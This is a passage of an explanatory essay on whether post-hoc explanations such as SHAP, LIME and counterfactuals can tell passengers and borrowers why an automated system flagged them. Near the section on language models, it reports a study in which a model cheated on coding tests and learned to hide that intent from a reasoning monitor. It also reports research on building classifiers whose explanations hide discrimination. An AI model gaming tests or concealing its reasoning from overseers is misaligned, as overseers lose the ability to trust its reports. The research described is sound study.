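| The decision to stop (1 or 0), against an early, card-paying, return traveller | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

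Both answers are correct. One explains why the passenger scored higher than an ordinary holidaymaker, and the other explains why they scored higher than other people who booked at the last minute. Sundararajan and Najmi see this flexibility as useful. They suggest that a refused borrower could get a baseline that matches them on everything they can't change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only what the borrower can change. The late-booking baseline is better for a passenger who admits buying late but knows that the cash entry is false.

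The passenger doesn't choose the baseline and may not be told that there was a choice. The choice is harder to see when the baseline is a background dataset, because it depends on which travellers are in the data. For example, if the dataset contains only card payers with return tickets, the late purchase remains the leading reason as long as fewer than a fifth of them bought late. Above a fifth, paying cash becomes the leading reason. An agency could therefore give identical passengers different main reasons in August and in November just because it had refreshed the comparison data.

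The explanation also depends on which output the program explains. The last row of the table is for the decision to stop, which requires a score of 60. Only the late purchase and the cash payment together can reach that score, so they share the credit equally and the one-way trip gets none. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) studied the same problem in models that estimate a probability. The choice of whether to explain the probability, its logarithmic form or the final yes-or-no decision could change which feature ranked first, and even whether a feature counted for or against the person.

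### Features that go together

Features in real data are rarely independent. For instance, people who pay cash may be more likely to buy at a counter, and people of some nationalities may be more likely to pay cash. When a method fills in a missing feature by averaging over other travellers, its designers have to choose whether the filled-in values should follow such patterns.

The program can fill in missing features from the conditional distribution, which means using only travellers who share the known features. If the payment was in cash, the program takes the missing nationality from other cash payers. It can also fill in missing features by intervention, as though someone had set the known values by hand. The program then takes the nationality from all travellers, however they paid.

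The way a method fills in missing features can change its explanation. In a smaller invented example, the score is 10 + 10B, where B is 1 for travellers who pay cash and 0 for everyone else. Suppose one traveller in ten pays cash and, as an extreme case, these are exactly the travellers of one nationality, which is in the data but not in the formula. The average score is 11 and a cash payer scores 20, so there are 9 points to explain. Filling in by intervention attributes all 9 to cash. Filling in from the conditional distribution attributes 4.5 each to cash and nationality, because knowing either one is enough to determine the score.

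Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that the conditional version, which Lundberg and Lee had proposed in theory, is a mistake because it credits a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such a result that a model uses a forbidden feature. They also trained a model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available measurements, but the conditional version credited the other seven as well.

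Rare values make this worse. If nobody else in the data shares any of a person's exact values, any one feature identifies that person, and the conditional version gives every feature an equal share. Bookings with exact fares and purchase times could easily have this problem unless the program groups similar values. Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how much grouping to do.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend the interventional and conditional versions for different purposes. They trained a model on loans from the company LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by their attributions. They then set up to ten features to average values, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional version can credit features that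 the model ignores, and changing those does not affect the prediction. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional version found more of the 40 because it spread the credit to informative genes that the model had left out.

For a passenger who disputes a cash entry, the interventional version better shows what the computer did. The conditional version could help a passenger who objects to the rule itself. The 4.5 points it gives nationality misdescribe the formula, but they reflect that the rule affects only one group. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to find this kind of hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but add that a simple correlation analysis can also find it.

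Intervention also has a drawback, because it creates combinations of features that never occur. A program might pair an online purchase with payment in banknotes, and a learned model's output for an impossible booking may be meaningless. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another approach for people who are willing to specify which features cause which others. The method also gives credit to a feature that affects the output indirectly, by influencing another feature.

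### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes feature-attribution methods as the most prominent way to get an explanation and calls the interventional form of SHAP widely used. It also proves limits on what such explanations can reveal about complex models. The term "SHAP value" still refers to more than one quantity. Popoola and Sheppard's 2026 survey defines SHAP by the conditional version, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates and compares both versions.

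Volunteers and companies maintain a free library, also called SHAP, which reached version 0.52.0 on 28 May 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Its tool for models made of decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no splits, also offers a choice between an interventional setting and a "path-dependent" one. The path-dependent setting needs no background dataset because it can use the number of training cases that went down each branch, according to SHAP's documentation. Path-dependent is the default in a rival library, shapiq, so an agency could change its explanations simply by changing libraries.

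As a small improvement, the May release of the library logs a message when it uses only a sample of the background data that a programmer supplies.

### What the numbers mean

The program compares our passenger's score with that of one baseline traveller and divides the 70-point difference among the features, attributing 35 points to the late purchase. That number has no meaning without the baseline, just as "ten minutes late" has none without a timetable.

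The attribution also describes only causes inside the computer. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the algorithm's inputs, and their method concerns the inputs. If a clerk typed "cash" for a passenger who paid by card, cash still gets 25 points. The 25 points also aren't evidence that paying cash is related to smuggling, so they don't justify the rule.

Passengers could easily misread the list as showing how much the score would fall without each feature. They would subtract 25 from 80 and conclude that paying by card would have lowered the score to 55. It would actually have lowered it to 40, because the Shapley value assigns half of the 30 points for the combination to the late purchase. The mistake does no harm if the threshold is 60, since both scores are below it. But if the threshold is 50, a passenger with proof of paying by card would think the proof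 made no difference and give up, when it would have cleared them.

Some tools, such as shapiq, can report the effects of combinations separately. The list would then show 20 points for the late purchase, 10 for cash, 10 for the one-way trip and 30 for late purchase and cash together, and the passenger could use it to work out the correct score. But a model with fifty features has 1,225 possible pairs, so a full list would be too long to be readable. If a passenger disputes a single entry, it is simpler for the agency to correct that entry and rerun the model.

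## Do post-hoc explanations show how the model really decided?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches how the model produced its output. For the invented score, anyone can check this against the formula. With a large learned model, researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. In one test, they retrain the model without the features the explanation ranked highest and measure how much worse it gets. That requires access to the model and its training data, which outsiders rarely have. It is easier to check whether different explanation methods give the same answer.

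### Different methods, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One described a refused loan where the first explanation counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and the second counted it as a reason against.

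The team then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features and labels each defendant as a high or low risk for reoffending. When the methods explained a neural network trained on this dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods agreed less on news articles, where every word is a feature. Most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both used the same image patches.

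Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, such as the effect of a slight change in a feature or each feature's contribution to the difference from a baseline. In the experiments on defendants, methods that measure the same kind of thing tended to agree. A defender of these methods could fairly say that they were right and people had misread them.

This helps only people who know which question they need answered, and even specialists seem unsure. When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers, the participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do in 86 per cent of their responses. A passenger would usually receive only one explanation and have no reason to suspect that another method would have given a different one.

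*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This may make a model easier to explain, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about how the model decided.

### The same method, run twice

SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the person fixed and ran the method five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background cases to fill in missing features. For one neural network trained on the records of 45,000 borrowers, the leading feature differed between two runs in 43 per cent of comparisons. In another example, one run listed the main reasons for refusing an applicant as credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length, while a second listed savings, checking account status and credit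 history. The model was highly confident about the refusal.

The problem was milder on two smaller datasets, where the same type of network kept the same leading feature in about 96 per cent of runs. Hwang and colleagues also found that a common stability check can miss the problem. It measures how much the attributions change between runs, and they changed very little. But people read the order of the features, and because several features had nearly equal attributions, a small change was enough to alter that order.

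Defenders of SHAP have good answers to some of these criticisms. For models made of decision trees, software can calculate the values exactly instead of estimating them from a sample of feature groups. An agency can also fix the baseline. If it always compares our passenger with the same early, card-paying, return traveller, SHAP gives 35, 25 and 10 points every time.

A repeatable answer may still depend on an arbitrary choice. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background sample with a small set of typical cases. The results became much more stable, but on the 45,000 borrowers the top three features often differed substantially from those found with the full background data. They do not call this an error, because changing the background changes the question. They recommend running the method many times and reporting how much the ranking varies. A passenger could learn, for example,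 that cash was among the top three reasons in nine runs out of ten, which is still useful if the cash entry is false.

Retraining a model can also change which features it relies on, even if its accuracy stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. Suppose that cash payment and nationality nearly always go together, and that an agency trains two equally accurate models, one relying on cash and the other on nationality. A faithful ranking must put cash first for one model and nationality first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

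### Hiding the real reason

People can also deliberately build models that fool these methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often don't resemble real people's data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this difference to build classifiers that discriminated against real people but whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless.

In the COMPAS experiment, the original classifier used only race, labelling African American defendants high-risk and all others low-risk. After the manipulation, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important one for every defendant in the test set. The manipulation was less effective against SHAP, which no longer ranked race first for 84 per cent of defendants in one version and 67 per cent in another. Across the three datasets, the classifiers disguised to fool SHAP made the same predictions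 as the originals only 75 to 91 per cent of the time, while those that fooled LIME always matched the originals.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of manipulation. Popoola and Sheppard report that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that no post-hoc method based on axioms can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. They conclude that post-hoc methods are structurally unable to certify that a decision process is fair.

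These were laboratory demonstrations, and they don't suggest that any screening agency disguises its models. Still, a passenger who suspects that nationality counted shouldn't be reassured just because it is missing from the list.

An auditor with access to the model is in a much better position, because they can take real bookings, change only the nationality and see whether the decisions change, or compare how often the system stops people of different nationalities. An auditor who can do this hardly needs the explanation, except perhaps as a hint about what to test. Explanations can give good hints, as when LIME's list of words such as "Posting" showed Ribeiro and colleagues that their classifier of online posts relied on irrelevant words.

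### Who chooses the explanation?

An agency can give a convenient explanation without disguising its model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. In a cooperative situation, such as a team debugging its own software, everybody wants the most revealing explanation. In an adversarial one, the recipient may use the explanation to challenge the provider, so the provider has a reason to choose one that reveals little.

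The provider makes several choices, including the method, its settings and the baseline. Suppose the agency compares our passenger with someone who also paid cash but bought early and has a return ticket. That traveller scores 20, so there are 60 points to explain. The late purchase gets 50 and the one-way trip gets 10. Cash gets nothing, because both travellers paid that way. Every number is correct, but a passenger whose record falsely says "cash" would not learn from them that the payment method mattered.

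Bordt and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot detect such choices, because there is no single true explanation to compare with the one they received. They say an examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that it is usually better to test the decisions directly. They conclude that anyone unwilling to leave this discretion to operators has to forbid opaque models and require ones that people can understand.

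Not every dispute at an airport seems adversarial. An agency gains nothing by questioning people because of typing errors, so it should want to find a false cash entry as much as the passenger does. Their interests diverge when the passenger objects to the rule itself, since an honest explanation might then become evidence in a lawsuit. A regulator could stop the agency from choosing a convenient comparison for each complaint by fixing the method and baseline in advance. However, a baseline that suits one passenger's complaint may hide what another needs to know.

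Post-hoc explanations aren't necessary for the written rules that DHS says its targeting system applies to travellers, because the agency could state which rule the traveller matched. Secrecy prevents that, and a better explanation method wouldn't change it.

### What can an attribution tell you about the model?

Even an honest agency that fixes its baseline and calculates exactly faces mathematical limits. Suppose a different score depends only on how many hours before departure a passenger bought the ticket. The baseline traveller bought 100 hours ahead and scores 10, and a passenger who bought 20 hours ahead scores 80. SHAP and integrated gradients must both attribute the whole 70-point difference to the purchase time, because it is the only feature.

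Consider two possible models. In the first, the score falls steadily the earlier people buy. In the second, it peaks at 30 hours, so buying ten hours earlier would have raised this passenger's score to 90. The attribution is 70 points in both, so the passenger cannot tell from it whether buying slightly earlier would have helped.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this for every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its output for the baseline. It is linear if each feature gets the share it would get on its own when the features in a model don't interact. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

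Someone using such a method might want to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the model responds to the feature at all. For any two such possibilities, a flexible class of models contains examples of both with exactly the same attributions, so a person who sees only the attributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

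The theorem applies only if features take more than a few values, which excludes the three yes-or-no features in the original invented score, and if the baseline includes cases outside the small range that the person is asking about. It is also about the worst case, so a method might usually work even if nobody can guarantee it. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on eight standard datasets and found that they can fail on average too.

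People do draw conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on how the treatment changed patients' survival. But a feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the model's output, for instance when its effects cancel out between the baseline value and the patient's value.

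The suggested remedy for somebody who wants to know what happens at 30 hours is to run the model with 30 hours. Once people have decided exactly what they want to know, many such runs can work better than a sophisticated attribution method. The plain gradient is also more reliable for very small changes, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Both remedies require running the model again, which a passenger usually can't do.

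### When is an explanation informative?

Günther and colleagues ask a more basic question, whether an explanation tells a person anything about the model that the output didn't. They start with the set of all models that the agency might be using, as far as the person knows. Learning the person's own score narrows the set to those that give that score, F_predict. The explanation narrows it to those that would also produce the same explanation, F_explain. Then they draw a random sample S of other cases and call the explanation informative if:

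Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

F|S is the collection of output patterns that models in the set F could produce for the cases in S, and ⊊ means that the collection on the left is strictly smaller. So the explanation is informative if there is any chance that it rules out a pattern of outputs for other people that the score alone allowed.

The main result is that popular explanations fail to meet even this very low standard when the model could be arbitrarily complicated. SHAP fails for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients fail for differentiable functions in general. The counterfactual explanations that software usually finds also fail, because they name a nearby case with a different outcome but not necessarily the nearest one.

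The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with that person. A deep enough tree can put any finite group of other people into tiny regions of their own and give them any outputs, without changing the first person's SHAP values. The theorem assumes that SHAP values are computed exactly, so exact methods for tree models don't avoid the problem. Collecting explanations for any finite number of people doesn't help either.

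Post-hoc explanations can be more informative when people know that the model is simple. SHAP is informative for trees with a known limit on their depth, and gradients are informative if the function's slope is limited and can't change too quickly. An agency could therefore make its explanations more useful by choosing a simple model and telling people how simple it is. Günther and colleagues add that being informative is necessary but far from sufficient, since a passenger could still learn almost nothing from an explanation that passes the test.

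SHAP may also be more informative for booking data than the theorem about trees suggests. The theorem assumes continuous features, for which two people almost never share an exact value, but millions of travellers share the value "paid by card". Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that divide the possible cases into a fixed grid and give everyone in a cell the same output, provided that every combination of features can occur. The invented score has only eight combinations, so shares of 35, 25 and 10 rule out many other formulas. But SHAP can become uninformative even for grid models if two features always occur together, as cash and nationality did in the earlier example.

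The definition is also strict because it counts only what a person can rule out with certainty. Engineers looking for faults don't need certainty, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can help guide them. A passenger who wants to use an explanation as evidence against an agency needs something more dependable.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in words, by writing out its reasoning beforehand or giving reasons afterward. This matters for travellers as agencies start to use such models, for example to search social media for grounds to refuse admission. An officer may find a paragraph of reasons easier to accept than a list of numbers. But as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the reasons can be plausible yet unrelated to the computation that produced the answer.

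Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be faithful than a post-hoc explanation, because the model can use it in producing the answer, but it can still leave things out. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They penalized it when a second model found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. The researchers therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the written reasoning.

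This experiment suggests that if an agency trained a screening model never to give nationality as a reason, the model could learn to stop mentioning nationality while still using it to decide. The experiment tested only one kind of penalty, so it doesn't show how often language models in general omit their real reasons.

As with other explanations, it is safer to test the model than to rely on the explanation it produces. If the explanation gives paying cash as the reason a traveller was flagged, someone can change the payment to a card and run the model again. If the traveller is still flagged, cash wasn't necessary for the result, although it may have been one of several sufficient reasons.

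Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs propose building explanations into the model during training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through a layer of concepts with human-readable labels, and the contributions add up exactly to the score for each possible next word. The model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The company has a stake in this approach, and part of the computation still runs through components without such labels. But the contributions are part of how the model calculates its output, whereas LIME has to estimate contributions from outside the model.

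### Does a strange explanation mean the decision was wrong?

A passenger may get a faithful explanation that looks absurd. Selbst and Barocas described how people use intuition to spot mistakes in a model, as with the asthma patients who seemed to be at lower risk. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) conclude in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that this intuition does little to help someone overturn a decision about themselves.

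In one example, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would increase an applicant's chance of approval, but the applicant reasonably expects the opposite. If the applicant is right and LIME imitates the model closely enough, the model's estimates must be wrong for somebody with similar data, though they may be right for this applicant. Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so the lender can admit the oddity and still refuse the loan.

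Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactual explanations and for anchors, which are rules stating the conditions under which a model's decision nearly always stays the same. These explanations can establish that a decision about somebody similar was wrong, but not that the decision being explained was. The researchers didn't analyse SHAP in the same way, but they expect that explanations alone would still not be enough.

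They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards. The first is an error in the data that changes the outcome when corrected. The second is relevant information the model never considered, such as our passenger's wedding invitation. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices during training, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but treat the same person differently.

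Suppose an agency could train 100 equally good models, of which 70 would flag a passenger and 30 would not. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong about whether the passenger's data justify a flag. If the agency picked one of the 100 at random, the chance of picking a wrong one would be at least 30 per cent, even if all the passenger's data were correct. A list of features from the chosen model would not reveal this risk. The agency would have to train the other models, which is expensive, and then tell the passenger that the models gave different results.

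Freiesleben and colleagues assume that decision-makers will keep to their own standards when shown good evidence, but acknowledge that this is harder to rely on when the two sides have opposing interests. They also recommend letting people see the data used about them and run the model with corrected values. With only three features to check, a passenger who saw the booking record would notice the false cash entry without a feature attribution. If the record had hundreds of entries, an attribution could help the passenger decide which to check first, unless the agency's choice of baseline had removed cash from the list.

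## Can a counterfactual explanation tell a person what to change?

A passenger who asks whether paying by card would have prevented the stop needs to know what the model outputs for the same booking with a card payment. A counterfactual explanation shows this, unlike a feature attribution, because a program finds it by running the model on altered inputs until the output changes.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by telling the person what change would have led to a different result. In its example, a borrower with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. This doesn't require the lender to disclose its model or the borrower to understand it. The EU's Court of Justice has since indicated that one way to explain a decision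 may be to describe how different data would have changed the result.

### Finding the nearest different input

Usually a great many changes would alter the output, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one. If f is the model, x the person's data and y′ the output they want, the program searches for the changed data x′ that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

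The first term penalizes an output that misses the target, and d measures how far the changed data are from the real data. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. It also repeats the search from several random starting points, because one search can get stuck at a poor solution. For d, they suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person's value for feature k lies from the middle value. Dividing by it puts income in pounds and age in years on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

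The choice of distance can greatly affect which changes an explanation proposes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a plain squared distance, the program mostly changed the earlier grades, because they have a narrower range than exam scores, and for one student it proposed a grade average of −1.6. With the distance above, it left the earlier grades unchanged and changed the exam score.

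This distance doesn't work for the invented screening score. If more than half of all travellers pay by card, the median absolute deviation for the payment method is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. We can count the changed features instead.

| Single change to the booking | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early purchase instead of late | 30 | Cleared |
| Card instead of cash | 40 | Cleared |
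| Return ticket instead of one-way | 70 | Still stopped |

The passenger therefore has two nearest counterfactuals, the early purchase and the card payment. The return ticket is not one of them, although SHAP attributed 10 points to the one-way trip. The programmer also has to set the target as a different decision rather than a particular score. If the target is a score of 59, just under the threshold, the program will recommend the return ticket once λ is large, because the resulting score of 70, though still above the threshold, is closer to 59 than 40 or 30 is.

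### From a different input to a possible action

The nearest counterfactual may be something nobody can do. One student in the law school experiment would have had an average predicted grade with an exam score of 33.5 and a different race. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* therefore replaces the distance with a cost and restricts the search to changes that are open to the person:

minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = the desired outcome and a ∈ A(x)

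Here a is the list of changes and A(x) is the set of changes this person could make. Nobody can change their age, for example, and people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. One suggested measure of difficulty is the largest shift in percentiles, so moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile of income would count as 0.20. For models that add up weighted features, the program finds the easiest list of changes or proves that there is none.

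In one experiment, researchers trained models on data from 30,000 credit card customers, varying how strongly the training discouraged the use of many features. This barely affected accuracy, but only some models gave every refused customer a way to get approved, and the median difficulty of getting approved, as the study measured it, rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle in the others was a feature that recorded whether the customer had ever defaulted on a loan. The lender could replace it with one that recorded only recent defaults. A screening agency that counted past trips to a particular country could similarly ignore old trips.

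Changing one feature can also change others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is $225,000. The $25,000 raise in the salary counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

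Side effects can also make the advice fail. In another of their examples, a model predicts a higher yield for a rice paddy at a higher altitude, but higher ground is also colder, so moving the paddy may not improve the predicted yield. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual is in general guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others. They propose searching for the set of actions that would work with the least effort, taking all their consequences into account.

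Telling a person what to change requires a causal model, an account of which features affect which others and by how much. As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out, learning one from data means assuming that no hidden factor influences several features at once, which can be unrealistic. A traveller who switches from cash to card may also switch from a travel agent's counter to a website. If a screening model used where people bought their tickets, the agency would need to know how often this happens before it could give reliable advice.

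### When nothing the person can do would help

A traveller who has no bank card and often has to fly to a sick relative at a day's notice can change only the one-way ticket on their next trip. Their two possible bookings score 80 and 70, so officers will stop them every time.

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, define a person's reachable set as all the feature combinations that the person could attain. An auditor lists the whole set and runs the model on each combination. If none gives the desired result, the person provably has no recourse in the machine-learning sense. The researchers did this for three public credit datasets with logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, and with XGBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

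| Dataset (people) | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home loans (5,842) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit (1,000) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The percentages are the share of refused applicants whom no possible change would have helped. They are minimum figures because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, such as getting younger, while real applicants also have limited money and time. On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could have left fewer people without recourse by choosing XGBoost.

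Ordinary counterfactual software can hide this problem. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, on the applicants in the FICO data whom an XGBoost model rejected. DiCE gave 42.1 per cent of them advice that was impossible to follow. It found nothing for another 42.7 per cent, although about half of those did have a way to get approved. About 15 per cent received advice that could work. Impossible advice can be hard to recognize when it involves links between features. For instance, an applicant can't follow advice to make their bank account two years older while their own age stays the same.

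American lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons, and they often choose these by SHAP or LIME score. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether reasons chosen this way would help applicants get approved. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 41.0 per cent of refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, 36.8 per cent would have had to change at least two together, and 22.2 per cent could not have succeeded whatever they changed. But 77.3 per cent of the lists of SHAP's top four features, and 92.7 per cent of those based on LIME, contained no feature that applicants could have changed alone to get approved. On the other two datasets, the figures for SHAP were 46.8 and 100 per cent.

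This test is a little harsh, since a list fails even if changing two of its features together would have worked. But the lists don't tell applicants to change features together, so someone who improved only one and reapplied would still be refused. Cheon and colleagues call these lists "reasons without recourse". They propose ranking features by responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to a feature that would produce the desired result. In the invented example, the late purchase and the cash payment would each score 1 and the one-way trip 0, assuming the traveller can change all three.

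If no change a person could make would alter the model's decision, one proposal is to withhold the explanation and alert the developer or regulator. That avoids false hope, but it seems wrong for people who want to contest the decision. Someone who will be refused whatever they do has an especially good reason to ask what counted against them.

The direction and size of a change matter too. In one case, an applicant who was using 99 per cent of their available credit would have been approved at 66 per cent but not at 55. Another, who earned $4,100 a month, would have been approved only if they had earned at least $581 less. When a model can behave this irregularly, people can infer very little about nearby values from a single counterfactual. Günther and colleagues prove, however, that counterfactuals become informative if people know a limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

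### Who chooses the advice?

Our passenger's two nearest counterfactuals are equally near, so somebody has to decide which to report. Reporting only the late purchase would hide a false cash entry. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that choices like this give decision-makers a new kind of power. A lender, for example, could recommend the changes that lead to the loan with the most profitable interest rate.

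Even an honest lender has to decide how to compare different kinds of changes, such as earning more and staying longer in a job. Based on its data, one lender might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor uses $10,000, so the two could give the same applicant different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for that applicant. A lender could collect more information about applicants' health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues warn that this would invade their privacy to serve their autonomy.

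Advice can also fail because it leaves out a factor that affects the decision. Suppose a lender recommends a higher income, so the applicant takes a better-paid job. If time with the same employer also counts in an applicant's favour, the lender may refuse the applicant again because that time has gone back to zero.

But advice restricted to things people can change may hide discrimination. A traveller stopped by the model that stops only late buyers of one nationality would have avoided the stop by buying early or by having another nationality. A program that considers only possible actions would report the early purchase and never mention nationality. In the law school experiment, the unrestricted search changed race for both of the black students shown and for none of the white ones, a pattern that a restricted search would have hidden.

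The agency could report several counterfactuals and let people use whichever suits them. Barocas and colleagues accept that this would help, but point out that enough counterfactuals would reveal the whole model. In the invented example, a complete list of single changes that clear the passenger already reveals most of the rule.

The model may also change before the person can act. Lenders routinely retrain their models, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. A lender could charge for that risk, but a border agency could hardly promise to let someone through next year regardless of what it learns in the meantime.

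### Can advice be both useful and stable?

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that it is sometimes impossible to give similar advice to people with nearly identical data, though presumably they should get it.

They treat an explanation as an arrow φ(x) that points from the person's data in the direction of the recommended change. It is recourse sensitive if, whenever the person has a way to get a good enough result, it satisfies:

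φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0 and some y ∈ T(x)

T(x) is the set of inputs that the person can reach within a distance δ and that give a good enough result. The explanation is robust if it is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the data never makes it jump.

One of their examples came from van Erven's frustrating attempts to find out why the Dutch railways had rejected a photo for a travel card. They imagine a program that accepts a photo only if the background is sufficiently lighter or darker than the person. Let t be the background's brightness minus the person's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program requires t to be at least 20 or at most −20, and that the passenger can change t by up to 25.

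If t is −15, only darkening the background will work, because reaching +20 would take a change of 35. If t is +15, only lightening it will work. The arrow must therefore be negative at −15 and positive at +15. If it varies continuously with t, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a passenger there gets no recommended change even though the program will reject the photo. The advice can avoid this only by jumping at some value of t. When Fokkema and colleagues tested a photo with too little contrast, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all failed to show how to fix it.

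The theorem's assumptions are mild. The benefit to the person must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and for some pair of outputs, changing from the first to the second must be good enough while staying at the first is not. The possible inputs must also include a continuous line longer than δ along which the person can move. If the passenger could change t by 40, "lighten the background" would work for everybody, and the conflict would disappear.

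By the theorem, for any such measure of benefit there is at least one continuous model for which no explanation has both properties. Other models may have one. When people only want a favourable yes-or-no decision, Fokkema and colleagues show that the nearest counterfactual is both recourse sensitive and robust if the favourable region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two favourable inputs stays inside it. Models that add up weighted features satisfy this condition. The photo test doesn't, because the acceptable photos form two separate groups. The theorem doesn't apply to the invented screening score, because a yes-or-no feature can't change slightly.

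If the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness. Counterfactuals can always point to a change that works if one is within reach, and in the simple yes-or-no case they change abruptly only where two or more changes are equally near. Such ties are rare, but many people may be close to one. The most promising solution is to report all the directions that work. A passenger whose background is as bright as their face could then learn that either a lighter or a darker wall would work.

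### Passengers and smugglers

A passenger at the gate can't change when they bought their ticket, so the explanation "if you had bought your ticket two days earlier, you would have been cleared" is correct but doesn't help them catch the flight. It might help on the next trip, if they can plan ahead and the agency still uses the same rule. But travellers can't change their place of birth or past journeys even for a later trip, and few can easily change their nationality.

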